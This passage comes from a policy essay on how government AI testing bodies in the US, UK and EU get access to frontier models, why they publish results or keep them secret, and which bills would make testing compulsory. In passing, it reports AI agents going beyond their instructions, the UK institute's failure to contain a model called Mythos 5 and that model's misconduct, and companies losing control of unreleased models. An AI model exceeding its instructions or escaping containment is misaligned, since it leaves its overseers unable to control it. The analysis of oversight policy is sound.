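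The August letter came from the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Khanna (2026) asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to justify the removal of two directors, the deletion of the May announcement, and the block on model assessments. Most of the letter concerned the centre's evaluations of Chinese models. Citing press reports, Khanna complained that the latest ones no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, and he asked whether the centre would test for them in future. He wanted answers by 1 September. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

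The rules for testing are secret too. The White House had not yet released its voluntary testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were still asking for it in October, according to Ashley Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that the secrecy could increase public distrust because of the risk of "abuse and cronyism".

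### How much secrecy is reasonable?

Governments have security reasons to keep some findings private. A Semafor column argued that the main benefit of early testing is to give the US government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep this private. Some tests also can't be published in full, such as those that check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can properly measure certain risks, including this one.

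These arguments justify withholding the methods and the most dangerous details, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold every result. In its report on Mythos Preview, the British institute warned about weakly defended networks. Companies could use that warning to protect themselves, and attackers learned little from it that Anthropic had not already announced.

Officials disagree about who should do the testing. CNN's sources said that some wanted to send it through the NSA, while others thought the centre was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder the work. Budd's suggestion that the two agencies work together seems the most practical. The NSA could handle the classified tests and the centre could publish the rest, provided the White House lifted its order.

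### Closer to the president

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters carried the story, which did not name the officials. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The two accounts may describe the same change, but the second does not establish that anyone had moved.

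Supporters think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the testers' independence does the public little good if nobody consults them. In June, the government forced Anthropic's model offline. The centre appears to have tested the model days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the evaluations had little effect on the decision, and senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more.

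Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. If this happened, outsiders would have trouble confirming it, because they cannot compare an unpublished finding with what officials say about it.

The recent record favours the critics. According to a Commerce official cited by The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the planned move. In those months the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its results, and Cairncross was one of the officials behind the halt. More White House involvement has so far brought more control and little sign of the promised prominence. Any lasting funding increase would have to come from Congress, where support for the centre does not depend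 on the move. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter of 13 October in which a Democratic and a Republican senator asked the administration to give the centre the budget and expertise it needs, and the capacity to test models independently.

The centre has little legal protection against being moved or silenced, because no law sets out its duties. Some members of Congress have asked whether it belongs in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, and have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives. The Energy Department has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move there might reduce the commercial pressure on the centre but would not reduce pressure from the president, who appoints the head of every department.

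### The British institute and its ministers

The British institute developed as a directorate of the science department, which also promotes the AI industry and signed the partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office. This change has not separated testing AI from promoting the industry, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

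He did both jobs in one of his statements to Parliament. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) began by saying that Britain should "seize that opportunity" of growth through AI. He then cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and told MPs about recent incidents, including the institute's own, in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. A minister who wants people to adopt AI has a reason to play down bad results, but also a reason to have the tests done well, because people are less likely to adopt a technology they distrust.

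So far the institute has published results that were awkward for its ministers and their partners. It described its own failure to contain Mythos 5, and it reported the model's misconduct while Anthropic was working with the government on public services. This record is better evidence of independence than a promise would be. But the institute can publish such results only as long as ministers allow it, and the American centre had also published critical results before June 2026.

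The institute answers to Parliament as well as to ministers. On 13 October 2026 its representatives appeared before MPs alongside senior government officials. Earlier in the same session, MPs had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The institute can also contact the prime minister directly. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office released the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day, though Burnham could have kept it private.

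MPs have paid more attention to scrutiny of the companies than to the institute's independence from ministers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the control of advanced AI. These include independent verification of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers, but none of the ten headings mentions the institute's place in government. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

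Before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) told its chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit ministers to any action.

Another dispute concerns ARIA, the public research funder that contributes to the institute's alignment grants. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. ARIA does not run the institute, so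 the case doesn't show that anyone has softened a test result. But it makes the grants harder for the public to trust, because Anthropic also contributes to them.

### Comparison with crash tests

The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. The agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses the damage, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot refuse to supply a car or send a specially prepared one.

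| | US road safety agency | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets the product | Buys it from a dealer | Needs the developer's consent before release | Needs the developer's consent before release |
| Publication | Routine, by make and model | At the institute's and ministers' discretion | White House ordered a pause in June 2026 |
| Standards | Sets binding ones | Gives advice | Helps industry write voluntary ones |
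| Duties set out in law | Yes | No | No |

The road safety agency is subject to politics, since it belongs to the Department of Transportation and the president chooses its head. But law and routine give it more protection than the AI institutes have. Car buyers expect a rating and would notice if the ratings stopped. When an AI institute publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no serious fault, never received the model, or had been told to keep quiet.

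The comparison is limited because the agency tests cars that are already on sale, while the institutes are most useful before a release. Also, a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help a criminal, whereas a published crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

An institute could still publish a short notice for every major model, stating whether it had tested the model, for how long and with what access, and giving its main results. It could keep the most sensitive details secret. Neither government would need a new law for this, and the public would know from a missing notice that something had gone wrong.

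## Would legal powers end the dependence on companies?

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the office could only encourage developers to comply until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

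### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office require technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this the foundation of the system, since the office cannot judge a company without reliable information. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't reply or that gives an incomplete or misleading reply.

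*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text of the act, also lets the office test a model to check whether a company is obeying the act, if the documents leave that unclear. The office may also test a model to investigate "systemic risks", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. In either case it must first consult a board of the member states. Its request to the company must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

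Article 92 allows access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could cover much more than queries, but it does not mention a model's weights, its chain of thought or a version without safeguards, so a company could dispute a request for any of them. The Commission must set the detailed conditions for access in further rules.

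If the office finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

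The EU has since amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 92, and the powers took effect on schedule. The proposal Christoph described in May did, however, give the office more duties, including supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

It is unclear whether the office has used its new powers. It could demand documents or open talks with a company without saying so publicly, and a fine within four months would be unusually quick. After the EU's law on online platforms began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

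The office's main weakness is staffing. Christoph says that the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The British institute already has more than 100 technical staff, but it has no right to see a model. Legal power makes skilled staff more important, because a company that hands over a model unwillingly has little reason to suggest the experiments that would reveal the most about it.

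### Could the EU have obtained Mythos 5.1?

The British institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September 2026, when the European powers had been in force for a month. The case is a useful test of how far those powers reach.

If the AI Office had asked for the model in August, Anthropic could have replied that the model was not yet on the market. Under Article 2, the act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but exempts research, testing and development before that point. The office could still have asked about Anthropic's internal tests, and Anthropic could have agreed to provide the model. But the office's right to insist was doubtful, and a legal dispute could easily have outlasted the few weeks before the launch. The EU's powers are therefore a poor substitute for the early access that Britain had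 lost.

After the launch, the office would have had a better but still complicated case. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and it is hard to argue that a product nobody in Europe can buy is on the European market. But Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model. If Anthropic sold Fable in the EU, the office could argue that the act covered that model and ask to test it without Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic would risk a fine if it refused. Even if it complied, the tests would start after the public had begun using the model.

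None of this would have given the British institute access. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't let the Commission order a company to give another government access. British researchers might qualify as experts, but they would be working on the Commission's questions.

The American government could also have forbidden Anthropic to share the model, much as it barred foreigners from Mythos 5 in June. European law cannot cancel an American order. The Commission could fine Anthropic for obeying it or take Fable off the European market, but its evaluators would still have no model to test. Removing a model from the market protects Europeans from some of its risks, but the Commission can do this only if the model is sold in Europe.

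### Three proposals in Congress

American law could require most frontier labs to have their models tested before release. The US centre's testing agreements with five developers are voluntary. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for compulsory testing, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

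| Proposal | Who would test | Access | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July, since revised) | Independent verification organisations | Continuous monitoring, in a June draft | Commerce secretary, by emergency order in the July version |
| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December) | Independent verification organisations | Early enough to inform a decision on release | The government, which would have to approve advanced models |
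| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Before internal use as well as release | Commerce secretary |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would put a Commerce official in charge of the private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks by the time they deployed it, though they could remove trade secrets and security details.

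The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found the July bill unusually promising. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objected that developers themselves would still weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. The government could halt the model, but the company would decide first. The revised bill is still the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

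Supporters of private verifiers have had to explain why Congress should not simply pay the US centre to run the tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the June draft, answers that "the tests don't exist yet". This claim is too strong for hacking, which both institutes already test, but closer to the truth for alignment. Private firms can also pay staff more than the government can. But they would need to be independent of the developers they check, which is difficult if those developers choose and pay them.

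Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Months earlier, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to accept them. His bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a company that kept testers waiting would delay its own product. Under the European system, the regulator has to ask for a model while the company goes on selling it, so the company can benefit from delay.

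The SAFE AI Act would give government testers the most direct access. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though Celeste Maloy is the only Republican who backs it. The outline its sponsors published on 19 November includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It also adds testing before internal use, which is important because a model can cause trouble inside a lab long before its release. The draft would also let the US centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, something existing institutes have no say in.

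But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it at the start of 2027, the evaluators would not arrive until the middle of 2028.

All three proposals would also need enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for mandatory testing, warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the US centre's earlier name). It counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. If the centre divided the technical staff that IFP thinks it can afford among five labs, each lab would get about six to eight people, and nobody would be left to test Chinese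 models or write guidance. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar complaint about the July bill named in its title.

The White House has meanwhile begun issuing instructions to developers. Its AI task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such instructions can take effect much sooner than a law, but a president can drop them without asking Congress.

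### Britain's debate over a bill

In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. AISI has not asked for new powers, and its statement of 12 October on technical best practice did not seek mandatory requirements.

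Waiting to legislate has some advantages. International rules could give British testers an agreed place alongside American ones, which a British law alone could not do. If ministers legislate now, they also risk writing detailed requirements that soon go out of date. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that there is no consensus on which risks are most pressing, and much uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems. It adds that the government knows less about the models than their developers do, which makes enforcement harder.

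A government's lack of knowledge is also an argument for a law on access, which would give it a reliable way to learn more. To give testers a right to see a model, Parliament would have to define which models the right covered, when a company had to provide them and how deep the access went. These questions are difficult, but much narrower than the question of what a safe model is, and Parliament could answer them without deciding which risks are acceptable.

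Governments may take years to agree on international principles, and a government could sign them without giving anyone a right to test. Until Parliament acts, the institute will still rely on the labs' goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as "no longer certain" after the autumn dispute over access.

### Would compulsion make companies less open?

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies are more candid with researchers than with a regulator. A developer can show a friendly institute an unfinished model and admit what it doesn't understand. Anthropic, for example, let the British institute read Mythos 5's full chains of thought for an investigation that was bound to embarrass the company. If a misleading answer could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would check every reply.

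But a company that decides what to share may not share everything. Even in that investigation, the researchers lacked detailed information about the model's training. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for mandatory, independent audits.

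Voluntary testing can also be faster. The British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. An evaluation under Article 92 would require consultation with the member states and a formal request before anyone could test the model. But that speed depends on everyone agreeing, and the institute published nothing on Mythos 5.1 until seven weeks after the launch.

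Supporters of voluntary access can also point out that Britain has had more access than the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could start testing Mythos 5, whereas the British institute had the model before release. This is weaker evidence against legal powers than it seems, because the cybersecurity agency is separate from the AI Office, whose powers had only just taken effect, and the American government was restricting foreign access at the time. Still, having a powerful regulator in the EU did not quickly get European testers access to the model.

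A government can also combine cooperation with compulsion, as the EU is trying to do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed its voluntary Code of Practice before the AI Office could enforce anything, though they knew its powers were coming. According to Christoph, the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send more demands for information to other companies. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. The office can hold talks with a developer before demanding access, and if a developer makes promises in talks about a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

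Britain could try a similar combination by passing a narrow law that took effect only when voluntary access failed. The law might require any company selling a frontier model in Britain to give it to the institute a few weeks before release, in a form suitable for testing. A separate regulator could issue the demand and any fine, so that the institute's researchers would not have to be both partners and inspectors. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that the institute's findings could lead to a demand from the regulator. That loss would be acceptable in return for a dependable minimum of access, provided the law left joint research voluntary.

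Such a law would have given Anthropic a reason to provide Mythos 5.1 even if it preferred not to. It might also have helped in September. As far as is publicly known, the White House made a request, not a legal order, and a duty in British law would have given the companies grounds to decline it. But a company could have delayed the duty by launching its model in Britain later than elsewhere.
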